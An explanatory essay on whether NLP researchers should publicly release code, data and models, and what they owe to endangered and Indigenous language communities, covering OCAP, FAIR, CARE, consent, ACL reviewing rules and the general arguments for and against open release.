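# Releasing code, data and models in NLP research, and what is owed to the language communities they come from

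## What NLP researchers release, and to whom

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in applications such as machine translation, speech recognition, spell-checking and chatbots. For most papers, NLP researchers also make what the field calls artefacts, such as collections of recordings, programs or trained models. They can put these online for anyone, keep them, or give them to the people whose language went into them. Hardly anyone considers the last option for English, but it may matter more than anything in the paper when a language has a few hundred speakers and the recordings came from a handful of elders whom everyone locally can name.

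### Data, code, models and tools

In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) counted the artefacts that NLP papers reuse and release, and sorted them into data, code, language models and tools.

Data include text, recordings, and sentences paired with their translations. Unlabelled data are plain text or sound. Labelled data also contain answers that people have added, such as a transcript of a recording or the part of speech of each word. Code consists of the programs that clean the data, train a system on them and score the result, and other research groups need it to repeat the work. A trained model is a large file of numbers produced by training, which others can use or adapt without repeating that training. A tool is a finished product for people who do not program, such as a dictionary app or a keyboard that corrects spelling.

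A speaker of the language can use a tool right away and can listen to the recordings in a dataset, but will get little from code or a bare model without a programmer's help. Where researchers put their work reflects this. Among 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 that promised a release, Ranathunga and colleagues found most of the code and data on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Most tools had their own web addresses, on personal or university sites.

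Models for very small languages are often sets of hand-written rules rather than neural networks. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, describes the usual kind, the finite-state transducer, which a program can use to split an inflected word into its parts or build one from its stem. Rules are accurate and easy to correct, which suits a spell-checker, but no rule set contains every word. Neural networks can handle unseen words but make more mistakes. Hämäläinen suggests combining the two, partly by using the rules to generate training text for the network. Unlike ordinary code, the rules also document the grammar of a language that few linguists have described.

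A dataset in one language usually cannot serve another, because a system trained on Dutch sentences learns Dutch words and Dutch word order. Ranathunga and colleagues allow an exception for some training methods, such as training on several tasks at once. Multilingual models also carry some knowledge across languages, though how much varies a great deal. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) examines 2019 results for a system trained on many languages together, which had to match English sentences with their counterparts in other languages. The error rate was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.71% for Amharic, although both are Semitic languages. Joshi and colleagues point to grammar, since Amharic has nine structural traits that none of the better-resourced languages share, and Arabic has none. But grammar is at best part of the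 explanation, because in the same results Breton, with seven such traits, had an error rate of 83.50%, while Kabyle, with eight, had 39.10%. The amount of text available for each language probably matters too.

Sometimes the problem is in how characters are encoded. Hämäläinen gives the example of the Skolt Sámi word *kuälmadlåkka*, which can look identical in two files but fail to match because one file stores *ä* as a single character and the other stores it as an *a* followed by a separate mark. People who develop software for a widely spoken language may never have encountered this problem, and a researcher who cannot read the language they are working on may not notice it.

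### "Low-resource" and "endangered"

Researchers use "low-resource" for a language with little digital data, but they have never agreed how little. Hämäläinen found work that applies the label to Bengali (228 million speakers), Dutch (24 million), Finnish (5 million) and even Chinese. Hämäläinen, a native Finnish speaker, objects that Finns have television, novels and schooling up to the doctorate in their own language, so the material exists and somebody only has to collect it.

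In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found no shared definition of the term. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data. Other criteria were poverty or exclusion from schools and government; a shortage of speakers, experts or devices; missing software; and a community's lack of say over what researchers build.

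"Endangered" describes whether children are still learning the language. An expert group convened by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, set out a scale of endangerment in *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003). Later lists renamed some of the grades, and TermCoord, a European terminology site, defines the newer labels.

| Grade | Label in 2003 | Later label | Who speaks the language |
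|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | Safe | All generations |
| 4 | Unsafe | Vulnerable | Most children, though perhaps only at home |
| 3 | Definitively endangered | Definitely endangered | Parents and older; children no longer learn it at home as a mother tongue |
| 2 | Severely endangered | Severely endangered | Grandparents and older; parents may understand it but do not pass it on |
| 1 | Critically endangered | Critically endangered | A few of the oldest people, who seldom use it |
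| 0 | Extinct | Extinct | Nobody |

The group treated the number of speakers as a separate factor and warned against judging a language by any single factor. Bashkir, in Russia, counts as vulnerable despite having more than 1.6 million speakers.

Skolt Sámi, spoken in northern Finland, is severely endangered, with about 300 native speakers. Yet it has an extensive digital dictionary, a working transducer for its word forms and professional interpreters, whom Hämäläinen heard at a cultural event in Inari. Komi-Zyrian is definitely endangered, with some 217,000 speakers. All Russian law texts are translated into Komi, and a local laboratory keeps the translations aligned with the originals, which makes them close to ideal material for machine translation. An endangered language can therefore be quite well equipped for a particular task even when a language with millions of speakers has almost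 nothing.

Most NLP papers that need a scale for how much data a language has use the one from Joshi and colleagues. They counted labelled datasets in the large catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and sorted languages into six classes. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) restates the scheme and gives 28 as the number of languages in class 3.

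| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled, almost no labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Greenlandic |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much unlabelled, too little labelled | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
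| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled, somewhat less labelled than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Class 0 languages average more than 450,000 speakers each, so the class is not a list of dying languages. Papers have described both Bengali and Dutch as "low-resourced", but both are in the upper half of the scale.

The scheme is crude, as its users know. It counts each dataset as one unit whatever its size, and the two catalogues list little for small languages. Ranathunga and colleagues use a later version that covers 6,419 languages and adds the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but 6,135 languages are still in class 0. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes measuring unlabelled text by Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web, because the present method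 leaves even Swahili in class 2. Languages in the same class can also be in very different situations. Nigatu and colleagues compare Cherokee and Greenlandic, which are both in class 1. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers among 300,000 Cherokee people, while Greenlandic has about 50,000 speakers and is a working language of government.

### Release to the public, return to the community

Open release means putting code, data or models where anyone can obtain them, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Return means giving them to the language community in a form it can use and control. The community includes the people who speak the language or claim it by descent, and any bodies they recognise as representing them. A researcher can do either without the other. Hämäläinen writes that not releasing endangered-language resources may look like appropriation. "Releasing" here has to cover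 both open release and return, and the remedy depends on which is missing.

A team can easily release a spell-checker to both researchers and speakers of the language. It can publish the word list and rules under an open licence, and also work with the local school to install the program and fix the problems teachers report. Hämäläinen's group came close to this in its Skolt Sámi work. It took its dictionary-editing system to Inari to work with two Skolt Sámi editors, and its programming library for the related languages is on GitHub.

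If researchers do no more than post a translation model on Hugging Face with instructions in English, only people who can write a script and have a suitable processor can run it. An engineer on another continent can have it working in minutes, while a speaker of the language with an old phone cannot use it, even though no rule prevents it. According to one paper in the review by Nigatu and colleagues, the elders who hold the material speakers value most may also have the least access to technology.

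The reverse case is a private local corpus, with recordings on a server that the community runs and opens to its members on its own terms. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) mentions tribal databases of this sort and Mukurtu, a content-management system for Indigenous collections. Outside researchers cannot download such a corpus, so they cannot independently check the results of a paper that uses it.

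Some files stay on a researcher's drive, where neither the public nor the community can get at them. Hämäläinen complains of annotated datasets that sit "hidden on a hard drive" while others call the language low-resourced. The complaint concerned majority languages, where somebody could at least redo the annotation, but nobody can recreate data collected from a language's last fluent speakers once they have died.

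Some Nordic corpora are available only through a search page called Korp, where visitors can look up sentences. Hämäläinen judges that this gives NLP researchers nothing of value, but it might be enough for a speaker who wants to know how people used a word. Writing only that a team "withheld its data" therefore leaves out whether it withheld the data from the public, the community, or both.

### Whose decision it is: OCAP, consent, FAIR and CARE

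In 1994 the Canadian government decided to leave First Nations people living on reserves out of three national surveys. The Assembly of First Nations formed a committee in 1996 to run a health survey of its own, and in 1998, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*, that committee established the principles now known as OCAP. The letters stand for ownership, control, access and possession. The Centre defines them in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*:

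- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- **Control:** it may seek control over every stage of research that affects it.
- **Access:** it must be able to reach data about itself wherever they are, and may decide who else can.
- **Possession:** it has physical custody, which is how it can enforce ownership.

One motive for OCAP was the complaint that researchers never brought their results back. OCAP belongs specifically to First Nations, and other peoples have written their own rules. *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* (2026), for example, presents Métis principles.

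Indigenous data sovereignty is the wider claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, including recordings and texts in their languages. Carroll and colleagues trace it to the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007. Article 13, as the Native American Rights Fund quotes it, includes a right to revitalise languages and transmit them to future generations.

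The same Declaration is the main source for free, prior and informed consent. In a 2013 note, *Free, Prior and Informed Consent of Indigenous Peoples*, the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights defines each word. "Free" excludes coercion, intimidation and manipulation. "Prior" means well before anyone authorises or starts the work, with time for the community to deliberate. "Informed" covers the project's purpose, scope, duration, likely effects and reversibility. The people concerned decide collectively, through institutions they choose, and need not be unanimous. A signed form from one speaker therefore does not amount to consent in this sense. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adds, in *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)*, that a people may withdraw consent at any point. Withdrawal is hard to carry out fully after an open release, because a community can close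 a corpus on its own server but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The FAIR principles come from scientific data management. Participants at a 2014 workshop in Leiden drafted them, a working group refined them, and Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) published them in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. Under these principles, data should be findable (with a lasting identifier and a searchable description), accessible (through a known procedure), interoperable (in shared formats) and reusable (with a licence and a record of where the data came from). The principles also cover code and tools, and they put unusual emphasis on machines being able to find and use data they have not processed before.

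According to the Australian Research Data Commons' *CARE Principles*, CARE was a response to FAIR, which fell short on the rights and interests of Indigenous peoples. The Research Data Alliance's Indigenous data sovereignty group wrote the text, which appeared as the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under authority to control, the text lists a right to free, prior and informed consent in the collection and use of data. It also says that Indigenous data must be accessible to Indigenous nations, which means returning it to them, and that those nations should lead in governing access, which covers the decision about public release.

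FAIR does not require data to be open, so it does not contradict CARE outright. Wilkinson and colleagues say that holders of sensitive data can meet much of FAIR by publishing a good description of the data and clear rules for requesting access, without releasing the data. A community archive could do this. Carroll and colleagues find well-documented data easier to manage under CARE, because the documentation records where the data came from.

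FAIR and CARE differ over how data should be reused. FAIR aims to make it as easy as possible for strangers, or their software, to reuse data for purposes nobody foresaw. Under CARE, the community's values govern future uses, and use depends on a continuing relationship with the people concerned. This makes reuse harder, in part deliberately. A researcher can check alone whether a dataset is FAIR, but meeting CARE requires talking to people, who may refuse. A speech corpus with a permanent identifier, a standard format and an open licence could fully satisfy FAIR even if the speakers' community never agreed to its publication. Tribal databases follow CARE but generally fall short of FAIR, mostly because they lack standard descriptions.

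Carroll and colleagues want data to be "as open as determined by Indigenous communities", and suggest a machine-readable marker to show where a user must ask permission. That seems workable for a catalogue, but less so for a web crawler that ignores markers. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) treats CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data. It says that projects should lead with CARE when they make data FAIR, and that a people's own rules come first where they exist. For Skolt Sámi, those rules would include the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles, which the Alliance lists among its local resources. According to *Open science in Sámi research*, a Sámi branch of the Alliance has been working since June 2021 to adapt CARE to the region.

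CARE and OCAP are written for Indigenous peoples, but not every endangered language is Indigenous. No equally detailed code covers the other languages, though UNESCO's experts reported as early as 2003 that speakers of endangered languages in general were demanding informed consent, a veto, and a say in how researchers share their results.

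## What conferences and journals ask authors to release

NLP researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the best-known ones belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. These conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, so one set of written rules covers several of them. Authors submit a paper to a common pool, volunteers review it, and the authors then offer it to a particular conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. As of late 2026, the rules require authors to give a lot of information about their code and data, but do not require them to release either.

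### The ACL's code of ethics and checklist

The ACL adopted the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is meant for computing professionals in general. The ACL reworded one section, on violations, to say that members should consider reporting breaches to the ACL, but it added nothing about releasing code or data.

More detailed rules are in the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which authors fill in when they submit. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced it "to inform and educate", in place of separate checklists for ethics and reproducibility. It builds partly on a proposal by Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), who examined the legal and ethical principles for collecting and sharing text and the tensions between them. In the current version from ACL Rolling Review, these are the questions that matter most for a dataset made with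 a language community:

| Question | What authors report | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Licence or terms of use | Authors who release something should put a licence in the package |
| B3 | Intended use | The terms of release should fit the terms on which the authors obtained the data |
| B4 | Names, identifying details, offensive content | If a search could still identify speakers, the paper should discuss possible harm |
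| B5 | Languages, subject matter and groups covered | Authors can use existing templates, such as data statements |
| D3 | Whether and how people consented | For example, whether instructions explained how the authors would use the data |
| D4 | Approval by an ethics board | The first submission should not name the board if that would reveal who the authors are |

All six ask for disclosure, and the checklist has no question about whether authors will release anything. An older checklist, Dodge's *NLP Reproducibility Checklist V1.2*, came close by listing "a link to a downloadable version" for every dataset used. The current guidance asks only for a web address, "if possible", for artefacts that authors took from someone else.

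Authors may also answer "no" to any checklist question if they explain why, and ACL Rolling Review states that a "no" is not grounds for rejection. But authors who systematically leave out explanations face desk rejection, in which the chairs turn the paper down without a full review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conferences now publish each accepted paper's checklist with the paper, starting with EMNLP, one of the ACL's main meetings.

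Some of the questions can count against release. Suppose speakers recorded stories for a school dictionary and agreed to nothing else. An open licence that allows any use would be hard to justify under B3, because it goes beyond the terms on which the researchers got the recordings.

The checklist is weaker on consent because it deals with individuals. An author could answer every question properly without consulting the community's own institutions, such as an elected body. A signed form from each speaker would be a good answer to D3, and the guidance to B2 even allows authors to use data without consent if they argue for a legal basis, such as public-interest research under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Siri and colleagues (2026), in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, find that the GDPR regulates individuals'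 data robustly but offers limited safeguards for collective rights. They were writing about health research, but the gap would be the same for a speech corpus.

### What happens when authors do not release

In its call for papers, ACL Rolling Review "encourages" authors to submit software and data as optional supplementary material. Its pre-submission advice also encourages, but does not require, data sheets and model cards, which are standard descriptions of a dataset or model. The call lists many grounds for desk rejection, including a missing limitations section, invented references and hidden text meant to manipulate AI reviewers. Failure to release code or data is not among them, though the list is not exhaustive.

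The reviewer guidelines from ACL Rolling Review include a list of common problems in NLP papers. Under reproducibility, reviewers check whether the paper makes clear if the code and data will be public and, if not, whether the authors have given a sufficient reason. The guidelines do not define a sufficient reason, so reviewers must judge for themselves whether a company's trade secret or a tribal council's refusal qualifies. Reviewers who cannot find out from the paper whether the code and data will be public are supposed to look in the checklist, but the checklist has no question about this.

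The scoring is stricter than the guidelines, because a paper can lose points for keeping data private even for a reason the guidelines allow. On the 2025 review form from ACL Rolling Review, reviewers rate reproducibility from 1 to 5. Whatever the reason, a paper gets 2 if its contribution depends on data "simply not available outside the author's institution or consortium", and 3 if the data are "not widely available". This can affect acceptance, because soundness and reproducibility are the main criteria for Findings, the series for solid papers that do not get a place in the main conference.

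Reviewers give dataset papers a separate score for how valuable the new dataset will be to others, if the authors say they will release it. The lowest score is for "no usable datasets submitted". Soundness, the more basic test, depends on whether the paper describes the data, how the authors collected them, and how they differ from existing resources. The reviewer guidelines also allow a resource paper to come with only a sample. So the rules do not bar a paper about a closed dataset, though its authors may struggle to persuade reviewers that a resource nobody else can use is a major contribution.

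The closest thing to a release requirement is the list of contribution types that authors choose from when they submit. One type, "Data resources", does not mention access. Another, "Publicly available software and/or pre-trained models", does not fit a paper whose model stays private.

Earlier ACL advice singled out dataset papers, but it concerned how authors had obtained their data. The *Ethics FAQ* for ACL's 2021 conference told authors who were presenting new datasets to respect the terms of their sources and the privacy and intellectual property rights of the people who wrote the texts, and to check for signed consent where appropriate. It also warned that a dataset was not acceptable just because it had been used before.

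ELRA, the association that organises the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), does not require authors to share their resources, even though datasets and tools are the conference's subject. According to ELRA's *Second Call for Papers LREC 2026*, authors "are offered the opportunity" to share their resources when they submit, and a public catalogue called the LRE Map holds descriptions of what they share. Ethics statements are also encouraged but not required. The RESOURCEFUL workshop similarly asks authors to provide information about the resources they used or created, and ELRA "encourages" them to share these so that others can reuse them and repeat the experiments.

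The written rules of LREC and of the conferences that use ACL Rolling Review allow authors not to release their code, data or models. At the conferences that use ACL Rolling Review, authors who don't release them should expect to give a reason and may get a lower score.

### Schwartz's challenge to the ACL

These rules treat openness as desirable and leave the decision to the author. A critic concerned with Indigenous rights would object mainly to giving the author that choice. The ACL's 2022 conference had a special theme on language diversity, "from Low Resource to Endangered Languages". Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere*, welcomed the theme but argued that the ACL needed an ethics policy for Indigenous languages before its members did more work on them.

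Schwartz argued partly that the field had little experience with Indigenous languages. Schwartz searched 9,602 abstracts from the ACL's main conferences and journals, dating from 2013 to November 2021, and found only 11 that named an Indigenous language of North America, two that named one from Australia, and none that named one from South America. But Schwartz argued mainly that an Indigenous language is more than a very low-resource language, because it belongs to a people who have political rights and often have bad memories of outsiders who collected their words and built careers on them.

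Schwartz proposed four obligations as a minimum:

| Obligation | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Cognizance | Learn the history of colonisation and the part researchers played in it, and accept Indigenous philosophies of science as equally valid |
| Beneficence | Deliver something concrete that the community has asked for |
| Accountability | Build a relationship with the community's governing body before the project starts, then report to it regularly |
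| Non-maleficence | Examine possible harms well in advance, and drop the project if it would cause harm |

Schwartz bases the first obligation mostly on Indigenous studies, drawing on Linda Tuhiwai Smith's *Decolonizing Methodologies*, about the role of research in colonialism, and Shawn Wilson's *Research Is Ceremony*, which puts relationships at the centre of research. Schwartz also draws on Wesley Leonard's complaint that academics rank their own questions above a community's needs. For beneficence, Schwartz cites the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, including Article 31, on a people's control of intellectual property in its cultural heritage. The terms "beneficence" and "non-maleficence" come from medical ethics, as does the paper's Latin title, which means "above all, do no harm". On accountability, Schwartz argues that researchers already report to funding agencies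 such as the US National Science Foundation, so they can report to a tribal council in much the same way.

None of the four obligations is a rule for or against open release. Beneficence requires giving something back to the community. Accountability means accepting the community's authority over its language data, so whether a public release would be right depends on whether the community's governing body wants one or objects.

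Schwartz wanted to repeat the count of languages on the roughly 44,000 papers that Joshi and colleagues had collected, but could not download their dataset. Releasing a collection of research papers seems unlikely to have harmed any language community, so a policy can protect Indigenous data without excusing this kind of withholding.

Schwartz wanted the ACL to draft a formal policy, perhaps through its special interest group on endangered languages. Four years later, the main texts that ACL authors see do not contain one. The 2026 version of *Researchers*, ACL's page of advice on research ethics, repeats the checklist's headings and has no section on Indigenous communities. The full checklist comes closest under risks, where authors consider whether their work pays attention to "vulnerable or marginalized communities". This prompts them to discuss the issue, which is much weaker than requiring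 them to answer to anyone.

Parts of the proposal would be hard to turn into conference rules. A reviewer can check whether a paper names something the community requested, but can hardly check whether its authors have understood colonial history. Accountability also requires a governing body to report to. Schwartz describes each Indigenous community as a sovereign political entity and thanks the elected councils of Gambell, an Alaska Native village. It is less clear whom a researcher should report to when the speakers are scattered across several cities, or when two organisations both claim to represent them.

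### New guidance from outside NLP

In 2026, guidance on Indigenous data for authors and publishers came from outside NLP. A team of Indigenous scholars led by Lydia Jennings, an environmental studies professor at Dartmouth College, produced the *Guidelines for the Governance of Indigenous Peoples' Data in Scholarly Publishing*, which apply the CARE principles to academic publishing. Giampoala, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report that more than 100 people worked on them for over two years. The guidelines were out by March, and Dartmouth publicised them in September in *New Guidelines Created for Publishing Indigenous Data* (2026).

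Jennings is a citizen of the Pascua Yaqui Tribe and Huichol. According to Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026), the motive for the guidelines came from Jennings's time as a doctoral student and postdoctoral researcher. Jennings kept finding culturally important information that researchers had made public without the communities concerned fully knowing about it, agreeing to it or having access to it themselves.

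Giampoala and colleagues' guidelines address reviewers, editors and publishers as well as researchers. This differs from the ACL's system, where the author decides and a reviewer judges the explanation. But adoption is voluntary, and ACL Rolling Review's checklist, call for papers and reviewer guidelines mention neither the guidelines nor CARE.

Research funders can set expectations earlier than publishers, before any recording begins. The Swedish Research Council's 2024 guidance presents the CARE principles alongside FAIR. A researcher planning to record Sámi speakers would encounter both at the start, when it is still possible to ask the community what it wants.

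### Where the rules pull one author in two directions

A researcher might record forty hours of speech with the elders of a small Indigenous community, whose council agrees on condition that the recordings stay on its own server. The researcher then trains a speech recogniser on the recordings and submits a paper to ACL Rolling Review.

The council governs access under CARE, so the recordings stay where they are. The reviewing rules allow the researcher to keep them private and cite the council's decision as the reason. But a reviewer who follows the reproducibility scale will give the paper a 2, because nobody outside the project can obtain the data. The researcher could raise the score by publishing the recordings, but that would break the agreement with the council.

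Anonymous review makes the explanation harder to give. Authors must hide their identity, and under the guidance to question D4, they should not name the institution that did their ethics review if this would identify them. When only one or two teams work on a language, naming the council's ethics board could easily identify them. Reviewers then have to take the community's decision on trust. Showing them the recordings in confidence would not solve the problem, because the council would also have to agree to let strangers hear the elders' voices.

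If the researcher ignores the council and posts everything online, a reviewer who notices can ask for an ethics review. But ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* instruct ethics reviewers to argue from the ACL code and not to rely on "regional or national laws, regulations or practices". This is sensible because papers come from all over the world. But it seems to mean that a reviewer could not object simply because the release broke a regional code such as OCAP. The objection would have to rest on something in the general code, such as harm.

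A conflict can arise later even when everyone agrees at first. Reviewers score a dataset based on the authors' statement that they will release it. The call for papers has no provision for a community that withdraws its consent after the paper is accepted, as free, prior and informed consent allows. The authors must then break a promise either to the conference or to the community.

Small changes would remove much of the conflict. The checklist could include a question about who decided on release and whether the language community had a say. The reproducibility scale could separate data that a community controls from data that the authors simply withheld.

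## General arguments for and against open release

The ACL's reviewer guidelines do not specify what counts as a sufficient reason for keeping code or data private. Most of the reasons authors could give, like the usual arguments for release, do not depend on the language they work on. A team working on Skolt Sámi faces all of these general arguments, as well as the separate question of the community's authority over its language.

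### Checking results

The classic argument for releasing code is Pedersen's *Empiricism Is Not a Matter of Faith* (2008), which begins with an invented story. A researcher reads about the Zigglebottom Tagger, a program that labels the words in a text, and asks its inventor for a copy. Zigglebottom suggests rebuilding it from the article. The researcher spends three months doing so, and the result is as accurate as an old tagger from graduate school. A year later, Zigglebottom admits that the code was written by a student who has since graduated and no longer answers e-mail. The code that arrives is incomplete and undocumented, and the researcher gives up.

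Pedersen's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. NLP papers rest on tables of scores, and small differences in those scores decide how much readers think a paper is worth.
2. The systems are too complicated for a paper to describe every detail that affects the scores.
3. Readers therefore cannot rebuild a system from the paper alone. They need the software.
4. They usually can't get it, so they accept the scores on faith, in a field that otherwise demands strict evidence.
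5. The field should either attach less weight to small differences or insist on software that reproduces them.

Pedersen thought that caring less about scores and more about ideas would not necessarily be bad, but argued for insisting that researchers release their software, and imagined a time when journals would accept only papers that came with a working program.

Some evidence suggests that a paper alone is not enough to reproduce its results. Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, recall that Bikel rebuilt a well-known program for analysing sentence structure from its published description and got 11% more errors than the original. They also cite a harder case for Pedersen, in which Fokkens and colleagues failed to reproduce two sets of results even though the original author of one of the papers was on their team. The outcome depended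 on details that authors rarely write down, such as software versions and how the text was prepared.

In *What can the Zigglebottom Tagger teach academic publishing?*, Trosterud describes a program built with a colleague at the Centre for Sámi Language Technology in Tromsø to choose between the possible readings of ambiguous South Sámi words. In fully analysed sentences, the program left 1,121 readings per thousand words. When they repeated the experiment four months later, it left 1,248, although most of the other figures hardly changed. Trosterud recommends keeping numbered versions of both data and tools so that readers can get the exact ones used in a paper. The Tromsø group has done this for years and had reached version 66,023 of its files.

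The strongest reply to Pedersen is that an independent group could check a result without public release of the files, by running the system under a confidentiality agreement and reporting whether it gets the same scores. Other readers would have to trust that group, but this is much better than trusting only the authors.

Pedersen was writing about software and assumed that authors would make their data available, even if only for a fee. With a small language, nobody else can get the data in many cases, and other researchers then cannot reproduce the results from the code alone.

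### Saving work, widening access, public money and credit

Open release saves other people from repeating work. Of 355 papers that Ranathunga and colleagues read, 98.9% reused something from earlier research, most often code. This shows how much the field depends on past releases, but not that every release gets used. Much of the reused code came from general toolkits, and a script written for one experiment may never interest anyone else. Datasets rarely save work on other languages, as code does, but releasing one for a small language may spare the same few elders from having to record everything again.

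A related argument is that open release gives poorer institutions access to systems they could not build themselves. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that large companies have the data and computers to build powerful systems, and that without releases they gain even more control over what the field does. Release can also benefit small languages directly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points to multilingual models such as M-BERT, which others can adapt to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch, if the developers have released them.

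People who download a model may not be able to run it, and Solaiman says that ordinary computers are unlikely to cope with the largest models. A school might get more from a free website that runs one than from a download it cannot use. But the website's owner can change it or shut it down, while people who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

Pedersen argues that taxpayers should be able to run research code, even if few ever will, because their taxes pay for much of the research. These taxpayers include people who earn ten dollars an hour waiting tables. Pedersen concedes that this may sound "quaint or naive". The argument doesn't cover research funded by companies, which is a good deal of NLP research. Public money also pays for the researcher's time but doesn't buy the rights of people recorded for the research, who may live and pay taxes in another country. Taxpayers therefore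 have a better claim to the code than to the recordings.

Authors may also gain credit by releasing their work. Wieling and colleagues compared citations of papers from the ACL's 2011 and 2016 meetings. By March 2018, the 2016 papers that linked to their code had a median of 8 citations, against 6 for the others. The 2011 medians were 60 and 30, but so few of those papers linked to code that the gap could be chance. The 2011 average was lower for papers that linked to code, 71 against 84, because a dozen papers without code were highly cited. Wieling and colleagues also warn that authors who release code may be more careful, and that careful papers would attract citations anyway. The evidence that release itself increases citations is therefore weak, though there is little sign that it reduces them.

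### What each reason for withholding covers

Withholding code, data or models sometimes protects other people and sometimes protects the researcher or an employer. Researchers may sacrifice their own head start for the sake of openness, but not a speaker's privacy. Most reasons for withholding apply to only some of these materials, and a more limited release often addresses the concern.

| Reason | Whom it protects | Code | Data | Models | Lesser step |
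|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Speakers and writers | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | Release the code; let approved researchers use the data |
| Copyright and licences | Owners of texts or programs | Sometimes | Yes | Unsettled | Publish links and the collecting program |
| Leaked test data | Anyone who relies on test scores | No | Test part only | No | Release the rest; score systems privately |
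| Misuse | The public | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Release in stages, or through a website |
| Company ownership | The employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release what does not depend on company tools |
| Labour | The researcher | Yes | Yes | Less | Release as is, with notes and no promise of support |
| Rivals | The researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release on a fixed date |

If an author withholds both data and code but gives a reason that applies only to the data, the missing code is still unexplained. Privacy, for example, is a good reason to withhold interviews, but not to withhold the program that counted the words in them.

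### Personal data, copyright and leaked tests

Texts and recordings can reveal who produced them and what those people said about their neighbours. Solaiman lists privacy and consent among the reasons developers may withhold training data and information about the people who worked on it. Removing names helps with text but does less for speech, because people recognise voices. In a village of three hundred, people may well also be able to tell from the story who told it.

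Publishing a model can be unsafe even when the recordings it was trained on are withheld. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) list attacks that recover private data from a model among the field's dangers.

Access on request is the usual compromise, but it depends on everyone who gets a copy not passing it on. Solaiman calls such restrictions unreliable for downloadable files because researchers share within their own circles, though they still put up a barrier. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, leaked 12 days later. Sensitive recordings are safer on a server where approved researchers can run their programs but can't take a copy away.

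Copyright is mostly a problem for data, because publishers, newspapers and individual authors own much of the text that researchers use. It can also affect code. Pedersen describes projects whose members paste in code from many sources until nobody knows where it came from or what terms govern its use. Deciding at the start to release the program mostly prevents this.

A team can publish instructions for collecting web text instead of the text itself. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model it announced in 2019, on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and rated well, but it did not release the full collection. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built a similar collection for *OpenGPT-2* (2019) from a public archive of Reddit posts. They could not tell whether they had filtered the pages in the same way, because OpenAI had published few details. If OpenAI had published its links and filters,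 they could have made a closer copy, but not an exact one once pages had changed or disappeared.

A paid licence also respects copyright, and Pedersen counted corpora that cost money as available. But a fee excludes the poorer institutions that open release is supposed to help.

NLP researchers compare systems on shared tests. Once the answers are online, they can end up in the training text of later models, and a model may then score well because it has memorized them. Gokaslan and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their training text because several tests use it. Not every developer will do this, so test makers have a reason to withhold the answers. They can still publish the training data and score other people's systems on request, but outsiders then can't check the test for mistakes. If a language has only a few hours of transcribed speech, the withheld part may also be a large share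 of it.

### Employers, labour and rivals

A company can own all of a project's code, data and models. When Wieling and colleagues asked authors for missing code, some replied that they had changed jobs and lost access, or that the code used a company's own tools. Pedersen recommends releasing the code before anyone leaves. Former members of a project then have the same rights to it as everyone else, and a researcher who joins a company can keep using it without the new employer taking control. This doesn't help researchers who already work for a company. They can still release whatever doesn't depend on company tools, but readers have to take the rest of the results on trust.

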